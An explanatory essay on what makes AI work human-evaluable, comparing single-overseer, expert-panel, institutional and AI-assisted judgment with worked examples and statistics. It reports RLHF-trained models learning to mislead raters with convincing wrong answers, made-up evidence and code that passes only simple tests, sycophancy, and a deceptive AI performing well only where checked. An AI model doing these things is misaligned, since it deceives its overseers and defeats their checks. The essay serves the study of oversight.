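# What Counts as Human-Evaluable AI Work: Individual, Expert, Institutional and AI-Assisted Judgment

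## What it means for humans to be able to evaluate AI work

Work by an AI system is human-evaluable when people can tell good instances of it from bad ones. This matters in AI safety because many proposals for advanced AI would let the system write code, design drugs or do research, but use its output only where people can check it. Such a limit is an evaluability ceiling. The overseer is the person or body that decides whether to accept the AI's work. The meaning of "people can check it" depends heavily on whether the overseer is one person with a free hour, a committee of specialists, or a scientific field that can debate a result for a decade.

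Rentosertib, a candidate drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a convenient test case. The disease progressively scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Getting from target to preclinical candidate took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Zuojun Xu, the physician who leads the current trial, says in a statement from Insilico Medicine (2026) that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. Does the drug work, and is it safe?

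Suppose a lung doctor has an hour to evaluate the trial reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 71 patients received one of three dosing schedules of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Among the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day, forced vital capacity (the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath) rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). Among the 17 patients on placebo, it fell by an average of 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6). Those ranges overlap, the groups are small, and the trial's main purpose was to count adverse events. After an hour, the doctor can fairly say little more than that the drug looks promising.

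A committee that includes a pharmacologist and a statistician can learn more from the same data. Its members would want to know about the seven patients who stopped treatment because of liver toxicity. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that four of them were also taking nintedanib, an existing standard drug. The committee would also notice the quality-of-life results, which the investigators described as "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. But no committee can work out from 12 weeks of data what the drug does in a year.

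That requires a longer trial. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced a phase III study that is to enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks. Investigators dosed the first patient in September 2026, and Xu expects regulatory approval to take three to four years from the start of the phase "under favorable conditions". A doctor with AI tools might prefer not to wait. Insilico Medicine already uses its own platform, inClinico, to predict the outcomes of the program's trials. Such a prediction is available at once and costs little compared with a trial. How far to trust it is a separate problem, particularly when the same company makes both the tool and the drug.

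These four judges correspond to four standards of evaluation.

| Standard | Who judges | Time | Tools | Evidence in the drug case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One overseer | Minutes to hours | Own knowledge, no AI | The published results |
| Panel | Several specialists, together or separately | Days to weeks | Combined expertise, ordinary software | The trial's full data |
| Institutional | A lasting system of review, replication, use and correction | Years | Trials, regulators, reports from later use | New data that the system collects for the purpose |
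| Assisted | Humans with help from other AI systems | Hours upwards | AI that predicts, summarises or criticises | Existing data plus the AI's analysis of them |

The assisted standard can combine with any of the other three, since an AI can help a lone doctor, a committee or a regulator. The standards also overlap in practice. A doctor who trusts the 2025 trial partly because *Nature Medicine* published it is relying on an institution's judgment.

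### Evaluability as a relation

Whether humans can evaluate a kind of AI work depends on the property being judged, who judges it, the time and tools they have, and the error rate specified. The question of whether humans can evaluate rentosertib is therefore incomplete until these are stated.

The first term has to be a kind of work rather than a single piece, because anyone can judge one piece correctly by luck, and an error rate only makes sense over many cases. The property being judged matters just as much. A 12-week trial with 71 patients can reveal a common and early side effect, so it provides some evidence that a treatment is safe, but only weak evidence that it is useful and almost none that it is safe after five years. People also care about different properties. Mathematicians mostly care whether a result is true, while someone about to run an AI's code may care only whether it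 will delete their files.

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) uses "evaluability" in a similar way, to mean whether enough evidence exists to support a decision about a system. In this sense, something can be highly evaluable and still be bad, such as a drug that reliably poisons everyone within a day.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalizes how the ability to evaluate work depends on the judge. If a judge can't tell two cases apart, it must give both the same verdict. It can therefore grade a test correctly only if the right answers never differ between cases that look identical to it. For example, two molecules might have identical 12-week results, but one damages the liver after a year. A doctor who sees only those results has to give both molecules the same verdict, and will be wrong about one of them no matter how long the doctor thinks.

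Different judges may draw different distinctions, so a group that pools its observations can distinguish more cases than any one member, though it still can't separate two cases that look identical to all of them. Mahran points out that an approval doesn't show whether the judge could draw the distinctions the task requires. The basic model assumes that a judge either can or can't separate two cases. Real judges succeed only some of the time and use resources to do it, so the definition also needs a budget and an error rate.

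Limits on evaluators' time and resources are easy to overlook when considering a single piece of work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers with little extra effort, while even an improved checker must go through them one by one. A committee that can evaluate ten AI-designed drugs a year cannot evaluate ten thousand, even if each is no harder to evaluate than the first ten.

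A judge has two error rates. False acceptance means approving unsound work, which is work that lacks the property in question, and false rejection means rejecting sound work. Stating only one rate is useless, because a judge who rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero.

### Recognising, understanding and foreseeing

People who say that humans can or can't evaluate a piece of work often mean different abilities. They may mean recognising that the work is right, understanding why it is right, or foreseeing what will happen when people use it.

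People can recognise a good result without understanding how it was achieved. This is common in medicine, where a good trial can establish that a drug helps patients even though its mechanism remains obscure. It also happens in games. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions the 37th move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in a famous 2016 game. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour, and spectators could see how the game went without understanding why the move worked.

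Understanding without recognition is also common. Before rentosertib, researchers had proposed other drug targets for pulmonary fibrosis. Specialists could follow the reasoning but could not tell from it whether treatments would work, and those targets failed to yield effective therapies. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, make a similar distinction for scientific papers, which can be "understandable but wrong, correct but unimportant". They distinguish comprehension (what does the paper claim and assume?), verification (do the proofs, data and code support it?) and valuation (is it useful, and to whom?), and argue that each needs its own kind of evidence.

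The proposal also ranks types of checks, from noting that a paper is relevant, through checking single claims and auditing whole methods, to independent replication and successful use. What a checker can claim depends on which check they did. Someone who has run the supplied code can report that it produces the stated outputs, but finding out whether the result holds elsewhere requires replication with new data.

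When the work is an action or a plan, foreseeing is the most demanding of the abilities, and whether an overseer needs it depends on when they judge the work. Leike and colleagues have people evaluate outcomes, assuming that for many tasks this is easier than producing the right behaviour. An overseer who waits for the outcome can get by with recognition, but one who has to approve the action beforehand needs to know what it will lead to. For irreversible actions, evaluating the outcome comes too late to be useful.

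### "If he considered it at length"

Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, bases an AI's design on advance judgment of this kind. An agent, Arthur, estimates the rating that a human overseer, Hugh, would give each available action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur predicts the ratings and Hugh does not usually have to give them, one Hugh can oversee a great many Arthurs. Most thinking about AI safety had instead assumed machines that pursue goals, and had asked how to give them goals that humans would endorse.

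The attraction is that Arthur acts only in ways that look good to both Arthur and Hugh, but this also means the quality of the decisions can't exceed the weaker of the two judgments. An optimal chess program plays the best moves, including ones whose consequences Hugh couldn't anticipate, while Arthur plays the moves Hugh would rate best. Christiano answers partly that Hugh can rate smaller steps, such as how to explore the tree of possible moves, and partly that the imaginary Hugh can be a much better judge than the real one.

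How much better depends on what "at length" means, and the essay allows a very wide range. In one version Hugh gets "a few hours" to settle on his answer, which is the individual standard. Elsewhere he may have many assistants, which brings him closer to a panel, or hindsight and very long periods of time, which bring him closer to an institution. He may also have powerful computers, or Arthur himself as an adviser, and then the standard is the assisted one. These versions of Hugh would judge rentosertib on different evidence. In a few hours he would have only the data from 71 patients and a hunch to go on, whereas in hindsight he would also have the phase III results.

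Christiano has a reason not to choose the version that gives Hugh the most time to think. More time would make Hugh's judgment better informed, but after thinking about a question for an enormously long time, he might have different priorities or stop caring much about the real world. His answer after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions is closer to ordinary life and easier to predict.

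The generous versions have another difficulty. Arthur can try to predict what Hugh would say after a year-long drug trial, but if nobody has yet given the drug to 320 people for 52 weeks, Arthur's estimate of Hugh's well-informed rating rests on Arthur's own guess about the drug. Hugh contributes his view of which results would be good, but the estimate lacks the trial evidence that made the institutional standard worth having.

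### Judging the work and judging where it came from

People judge work by looking at who or what produced it, as well as at the work itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes two ways to find out whether an output has a certain property. Output-focused evaluation examines the output itself, while process-focused evaluation examines the process that produced it.

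His example is a string theory textbook. A reader can judge its accuracy by reading it and trying to follow the claims, which is an output-focused approach. Or the reader can consider the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. Most people who trust a physics textbook have done only the second, and reasonably so.

Evaluating work usually mixes judging the work itself with relying on beliefs about whoever produced it, and it can be hard to see where one stops and the other begins. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi for the night of a murder because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is relying partly on the story and partly on a belief that Bob couldn't invent a false story this detailed and consistent. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, and the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

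Carlsmith makes a similar point about an employee's code. A manager's review may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug the employee hid on purpose. The review as a whole can still work if the manager also has good grounds to think the employee isn't hiding bugs. When people evaluate a colleague's research, they usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do honest work. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so people may not be able to evaluate its research in the same way, even if the research is of the same quality. They would then have to rely more on examining the output.

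One way Carlsmith describes to assess AI work that people can't check is to study how the AI generalises. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train the AI on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some indication of how it will do on level 3. Carlsmith adds that an AI trying to deceive its evaluators could behave well only on the problems they can check.

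### What acceptance is worth

A little arithmetic ties these pieces together. Let p be the share of works that are sound before anyone judges them. Let s be the rate at which the judge accepts sound works, and f the rate at which the judge accepts unsound ones, so that f is the false-acceptance rate. Then, of the works the judge accepts, the sound share is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Take 1,000 works with p = 0.9, s = 0.95 and f = 0.3. The judge accepts 855 of the 900 sound works and 30 of the 100 unsound ones, so about 97% of the 885 accepted works are sound. This share is high even though the judge accepts nearly a third of the unsound work, mostly because there was little unsound work to begin with.

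If p falls to 0.7 and f rises to 0.6, the judge accepts 665 sound works and 180 unsound ones, and the sound share of accepted work drops to about 79%. The share drops less if only one of them changes, to 88% with p at 0.7 and f still at 0.3, and to 93% with p still at 0.9 and f at 0.6. To get back to 97% with p at 0.7, the judge would have to accept only about 8% of unsound works.

The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted work is sound equal the odds before judging, p/(1 − p), multiplied by s/f. Process-focused evidence affects both the prior odds and the ratio s/f. A producer's good record raises p. Knowledge of what the producer can fake changes f, as it did with Bob. If he can invent a false alibi that sounds as good as a true one, f rises to equal s, the ratio becomes 1, and the detective learns nothing from listening to him.

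Something milder may be happening to research papers. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, suggests that the visible features journals use to first screen submissions may be becoming less informative about quality as generative AI spreads. Zong and Zhang argue that good prose, figures and citations are a weaker sign of reliability now that they take so little effort to produce. For a reviewer who relied on such signs, f goes up even though the reviewer is working as before. If the easily produced papers are also worse on average, p goes down at the same time, and the two worked examples above show the situation before and after these changes.

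These rates can be measured, at least where the truth eventually comes out. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked the lead researchers of newly registered trials how likely their own trial was to reach statistical significance on its main outcome. Of the 104 trials with known results, 43% did. The researchers' average forecast was about 60%, and by a standard measure of accuracy they did no better than someone who answers "50%" every time. If a forecast above 50% counts as acceptance, the published percentages imply an s of roughly 0.76 and an f of roughly 0.46. The accepted trials succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 43% for all trials, which is a real but small gain for people who know the trial better than anyone. Only about one in six of the researchers approached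 took part, they had a stake in the answer, and they were predicting a result rather than inspecting a finished one, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the same people would judge a completed trial.

How high the sound share needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An acceptance rule that is right 99% of the time would be excellent for film recommendations but too unreliable for deciding whether to cross a bridge. In an example from Christiano, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives full marks to the best action and zero to everything else, Arthur drives across, because that is the best action 99 times in 100. Christiano advises that Hugh instead give a terrible rating to crossing a bridge that collapses and only a slightly reduced one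 to needless caution.

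## Judgment by a single overseer

Much of the human feedback that shapes language models comes from one person at a time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that this feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only a minute on an answer. Such judgments are cheap to collect, and one person can make hundreds a day. The person's knowledge, time and attention limit what they can judge, as does the size of the work.

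Extra time does little to make up for missing knowledge. GPQA, a test from 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists so that a web search would not give away the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-specialists with unrestricted web access got 34% right after an average of more than half an hour, and that people who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Guessing among the four options would get 25%.

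The non-specialists only had to recognise the right answer among the options, and after half an hour of searching they scored nine points above guessing. But the writers wanted questions that outsiders would get wrong, so these scores describe a hard case, not how educated people do on science in general. The non-specialists also had no worked solution to inspect, while someone checking an AI's answer often has one. Even specialists, working alone in their own field, were wrong about a third of the time.

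People also miss errors in material they understand well. For OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), researchers had people write summaries with an important but subtle flaw and asked others to assess them. Without help, the assessors spotted the planted flaw 27% of the time. Summarisation isn't a difficult task, and assessing a summary takes only about ten minutes. (An assessor who missed the planted flaw could still have marked the summary down for something else, so the false-acceptance rate may have been lower than 73%.)

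Even easy work becomes hard to check when there is enough of it. At two minutes a page, a 3,000-page log of an AI's actions takes 100 hours to read. In late 2025 an Anthropic researcher argued, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reviewing it directly. Help from another model was useful for long records, the researcher argued, only because there was so much to review, not because any of it was beyond human understanding. This argument was limited to those models and to whether their conduct was acceptable, not whether their research was right.

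### Is checking easier than producing?

These limits would matter less if checking work took much less ability than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, called it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and he thought it held for alignment research too. According to the alignment researcher John Wentworth in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Paul Christiano similarly thinks that verifying solutions is generally easy, so people can safely delegate a great deal of work, including to AI.

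Many everyday examples support the principle that verification is easier than generation. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that a program is useful to them without being able to write it. These examples come from a reply to another of Wentworth's posts, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, which disputes the principle's mathematical basis.

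NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved it, that some of these problems are hard to solve. Wentworth objects that this only shows checking to be easier than solving among problems selected for being easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

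Several replies argued that an overseer doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If you ask for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one you get does, you can send it back and ask for a simpler one. You can also demand a proof that it stops and refuse any proof you can't follow. This puts the burden on the producer, but it means rejecting some sound programs, since plenty of them are hard to follow. Wentworth answers that a hostile producer will look for work that fools the checker. Sending back doubtful cases doesn't protect the overseer from flawed work that raises no doubts.

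Outside formal problems, his objection applies even when the producer isn't hostile. He thinks that if he researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or fridge, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. He didn't know to look for them when he bought it, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. A commenter on the post had the opposite experience, and found that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever decisions they hadn't appreciated. Both accounts are anecdotes, and settling the matter would take deep research into many products.

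### A sudoku, a code change and a research plan

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku as an example of work that is slow to do but trivial to check. The checker looks for repeated digits in the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, then confirms that the printed digits haven't changed. These checks catch every possible error, regardless of who filled in the grid or whether they meant to deceive, so a careful person's false-acceptance rate is close to zero.

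Leike and Christiano are right about the completed grid, but checking a slightly different property can be much harder. A puzzle editor needs to know that the sudoku has only one solution. A completed grid isn't enough to establish this, because the editor has to rule out every other way of filling it in.

Suppose an AI submits 400 lines of code for a payment system, and one line lets an attacker skip a security check. The overseer can run the code and quickly see that payments go through. Checking security is more like the editor's problem, because the overseer has to establish that there is no hole anywhere. The AI can put all its effort into hiding one flaw, while the overseer has to spread theirs over all 400 lines. In principle, software can prove that code meets a specification, but Wentworth notes that writing down exactly what you want can take as much work as writing the code.

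Leike accepts much of this. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he says that people would struggle to evaluate an entire codebase written by a language model, since they are already bad at finding all the bugs in code. He argues that if a second model points out a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it. The Underhanded C Contest, where programmers compete to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, provides some evidence for this. One person who replied to Wentworth looked at some of the results and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

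But an overseer working alone has nobody to point anything out. So in the payment code case, Leike is defending the assisted standard, and he and Wentworth largely agree about what an unaided person can do. An unaided reviewer can still reject code that is too hard to follow, so the dangerous changes are those the reviewer confidently misjudges.

A research plan is even harder to judge. If an AI proposes a two-year programme on how to keep more capable AI systems safe, the overseer can check the budget, look up the papers it cites, and ask whether each experiment could tell the competing hypotheses apart. The overseer will find it much harder to see whether the plan addresses the right problem or leaves out something that will turn out to matter, because checking each part separately wouldn't reveal such a flaw.

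Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they can check whether a number went up. For what he calls normal science, they can use experiments and mathematics, and he thinks humanity has a good record of judging such work. For conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they mostly have to think about it, and the record of consensus and clear progress is much weaker. Some alignment research is conceptual in this sense. A plan for ordinary experiments also has a conceptual part, since someone must decide whether the experiments are worth running before there are any results. In Benjamin and colleagues' survey, even trial leaders were poor at forecasting the results of their own plans.

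An overseer can't always judge work by waiting for the outcome. Wentworth imagines the failed launch of a product that needed 100 people to each do their part correctly. Someone who built one component can't tell, even in hindsight, whether that component was at fault. A research programme with many dependent steps could likewise leave its overseer unable to tell whether a given step was at fault.

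So for a lone overseer, Wentworth's objection is strongest against the research plan. Leike's principle could still hold, because writing a good plan is also very hard, and judging one may well be easier. But the overseer needs judging to be easy enough for them to do, and the principle doesn't establish that.

### Training an AI on a person's ratings

The discussion so far has treated the rater's weaknesses as constant and the work as independent of the ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the work changes in response to the ratings. People first rate a sample of the AI's outputs. Developers then train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Finally, they train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

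Wen and colleagues distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a human would rate it highly, and what score the reward model gives it. Training directly increases only the score. If people tend to approve confident wrong answers, the reward model learns to score such answers highly. A convincing mistake then scores as high as a correct answer, so training favours convincing answers when they are easier to produce than correct ones.

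A hypothetical example shows how this affects the false-acceptance rate. Of 1,000 outputs, 200 are unsound. Of these, 140 have obvious flaws, and the rater catches 90% of them. The other 60 have hidden flaws, and the rater catches 20% of them. The rater therefore accepts 14 outputs with obvious flaws and 48 with hidden flaws, so the false-acceptance rate is 62 out of 200, or 31%. Training then penalises obvious flaws until only 20 outputs have them.

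The result depends on how the AI got rid of the other 120. If it learned to do those tasks correctly, 80 unsound outputs remain and the rater accepts 50 of them. The false-acceptance rate has doubled to about 63%, but the rater accepts fewer unsound outputs than before. If the AI instead learned to hide the flaws, there are still 200 unsound outputs and the rater accepts 146 of them, a rate of 73%. In both cases the rater is as good as before at spotting each type of flaw. A higher false-acceptance rate is therefore a problem mainly when the share of sound work hasn't risen to compensate.

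Wen and colleagues tested which of these happens, using two small language models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test for the problem, an average of 34. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests.

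| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Human error rate, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

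Correctness barely improved in any of the three, so this looks like the bad case. With the first reward, the readers ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They were still trying, since they used their full three minutes both before and after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

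After training, the question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more believable made-up evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tend to write. Its incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even when they passed a smaller share of the full set of tests than the untrained model's programs (26.8% against 58.3%). The untrained model's incorrect programs often failed the evaluator's first test.

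The best evidence that imperfect rewards caused the problem is a comparison in which the researchers trained models on actual correctness. These models did improve at the task, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong.

The experiment has important limits. The programming reward used no human ratings. It checked only whether a program passed the two easiest tests, although this check matched the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as those verdicts matched one another. The reading task also gave evaluators very little time, since most people would need about 15 minutes just to read the passage. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' ability, so the study can't show whether an hour per answer would have removed the effect. Its results are evidence about the individual standard when evaluators have little time, and they come from models that are now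 well behind the frontier.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF and found that the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. Misleading language also became more common. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, with smaller rises in unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These results show that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but they don't measure how often people accepted false claims.

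Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse one particular bias mathematically. Sycophancy here means endorsing what the user believes even when it is wrong. Let q be the share of a model's answers that do this before training. The initial direction of change in q depends on the covariance between endorsing the belief and the reward, which for a yes-or-no feature equals

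q(1 − q) × (average reward when endorsing − average reward when not)

If agreeing with the user earns even slightly more reward on average, training makes agreement more common. A modest preference for agreement among raters can be enough to cause this if the reward model learns it, even if the raters don't consistently prefer falsehoods. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty for agreement. This approach is promising for biases that developers know about, but it helps less with weaknesses that neither developers nor raters have noticed.

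A rater's shortcuts can fail even when nobody trains an AI against that rater, as they do for academic reviewers who still take polished prose as a sign of careful work. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes that reviewers mostly disregard the prose. They would then no longer be misled by it, but they would need a better sign of careful work.

### When work arrives faster than people can review it

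Software companies provide some of the clearest evidence of what happens when work grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been added to the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

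Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI caused only part of this rise. The main estimate of its effect, which controls for company-wide changes, is a 1.46-fold increase. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

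The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve without comment after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, so these figures don't prove that the reviewers became careless. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, which moved much of the work away from the individual standard.

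The change barely showed in the company's usual indicators. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

A steady revert rate is evidence that thinner review didn't let through much more code that broke quickly and visibly. It is much weaker evidence that review stayed good. A flaw shows up in the revert rate only if it gets past review, someone notices it, and they decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose 4% of merged changes are unsound and people revert half of those. The revert rate is then 2%. If 8% are unsound and people revert a quarter, the rate is still 2%. The second case is plausible at a company where people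 read less of the code.

Some flaws also surface only after the study ended, particularly those in changes merged in its final months. He and colleagues note that counting reverts and follow-up fixes misses defects, incidents and later maintenance problems. The total can also grow while the rate stays stable, and reverts per developer did rise, though more slowly than pull requests.

Another possible explanation is that the comments reviewers stopped writing had rarely prevented the sort of failure that leads to a revert, so losing them left the rate unchanged. Or the automated reviewers may have caught the problems that humans no longer did. The company's records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A direct test would be to plant known flaws in a sample of code changes, as OpenAI did with summaries, and count how many of those changes the reviewers approve.

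## Judgment by a panel of experts

A panel has two advantages over a single overseer. It has more votes, so one member's mistake need not decide the verdict, and it usually has more kinds of knowledge, so a pharmacologist can catch errors a statistician would miss. A panel can have one advantage without the other. Five specialists with identical training add votes but little knowledge. If a cardiologist and an oncologist each judge only their own part of a case, the panel has a wider range of knowledge, but each part still gets only one vote.

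### More votes

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem, which describes how a panel's size affects its accuracy. It assumes that the judges decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote, that each is right with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. If p is above one half, the panel's chance of being right rises towards certainty as judges are added, but if p is below one half, adding judges makes the panel less accurate.

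For five judges, the chance of a correct majority is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where the three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five judges are right.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 84% | 92% |
| 40% of the time | 32% | 25% |

Judges can be right half the time by flipping a coin, so if they do worse than that, something is misleading them. Wen and colleagues found that after RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing, readers were right only 41.5% of the time on one task. If the readers' errors were independent, a majority vote of five would be right about 34% of the time, so adding readers would make the panel less accurate.

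Expertise doesn't guarantee that p is above one half either. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable where a subject has regular patterns and the experts have learned them through long practice with feedback. Long-range political forecasting lacks these conditions, and expert judgment tends to be unreliable there. Judging a two-year plan for alignment research is probably more like political forecasting than medical diagnosis, so there is less reason to expect extra votes to help.

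Even when p averages well above one half, it may be far lower for the flaws that matter most. In the earlier hypothetical example, a rater caught 90% of obvious flaws and 20% of hidden ones, and so accepted 62 of 200 unsound outputs. Suppose five such raters vote, with independent errors on each output. The majority catches 99% of the obvious flaws but only 6% of the hidden ones, and accepts about 58 of the 200. Using five raters takes five times the labour but reduces false acceptance only from 31% to 29%, and all but about one of the unsound outputs still accepted have hidden flaws.

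The panel would do much better if it rejected anything that any member objected to. It would then catch 67% of the hidden flaws and accept only about 20 of the 200 unsound outputs. But if each member wrongly objects to 5% of sound work, the panel would reject 23% of it. A good discussion can reduce these wrongful rejections. If the objector can point to a specific flaw, the others can check whether it is real, which Leike argues is usually much easier than finding it.

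Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act prohibits acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that compares faces in a crowd against a database, unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If two reviewers would each confirm 10% of wrong matches and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 1%. The real figure is probably higher, because the system selects lookalikes and the same face may well mislead both reviewers. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, both would confirm 3.7%.

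The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat a second check as disproportionate. It also doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for this category.

### When judges make the same mistakes

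Correlated errors have a larger effect as panels grow. Suppose nine judges each give a paper a score, each score has an error with the same variance, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their average score is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for n independent judges. The panel is therefore only as precise as an independent panel of size

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, averaging their scores is as reliable as averaging the scores of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, nine judges count as 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent judges, and a hundred count as about 3.3. Adding more would barely help, because the total can never exceed 1/r. The formula applies to averaged scores, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes.

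Experts share errors for many reasons. They may have learned from the same textbooks, admire the same researchers or respond to the same persuasive writing. They may also all lack the same evidence, like the rentosertib committee, which had 12 weeks of data. Discussion can also lead members to the same error when a confident member speaks first and the others defer. Panels can ask members to write down their verdicts before they talk. This keeps the first votes separate and still lets someone who has found a flaw explain it, but it doesn't correct errors the members already had.

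Conference peer review provides direct evidence of how much expert panels vary. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes an experiment that the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ran in 2014. They chose about 170 of the 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, and the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Each of these papers went through the whole process twice, and its authors had to write two independent replies to the reviews. The conference accepted a paper if either committee would have.

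The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) compares the two.

| Year | Papers on which the committees disagreed | Expected disagreement if both decided at random | Reduction compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25.9% (43 of 166) | 37.5% | 31% |
| 2021 | 23.0% | about 35% | 35% |

The 23% disagreement rate understates how much the committees differed on which papers to accept, because they rejected most papers and even random decisions would often agree on those. In 2021 the acceptance rate was 22.7%. If both committees accepted papers at that rate, each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. The 2014 figures imply much the same.

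These results are worrying for authors whose careers depend on a single decision, but they don't show that reviewers are bad at spotting unsound work. A conference has to decide which papers are interesting and important enough to include, and two committees could disagree about that even if they agreed about whether each paper was correct. The experiments also measured agreement rather than accuracy, so two committees that believed the same false result would count as consistent.

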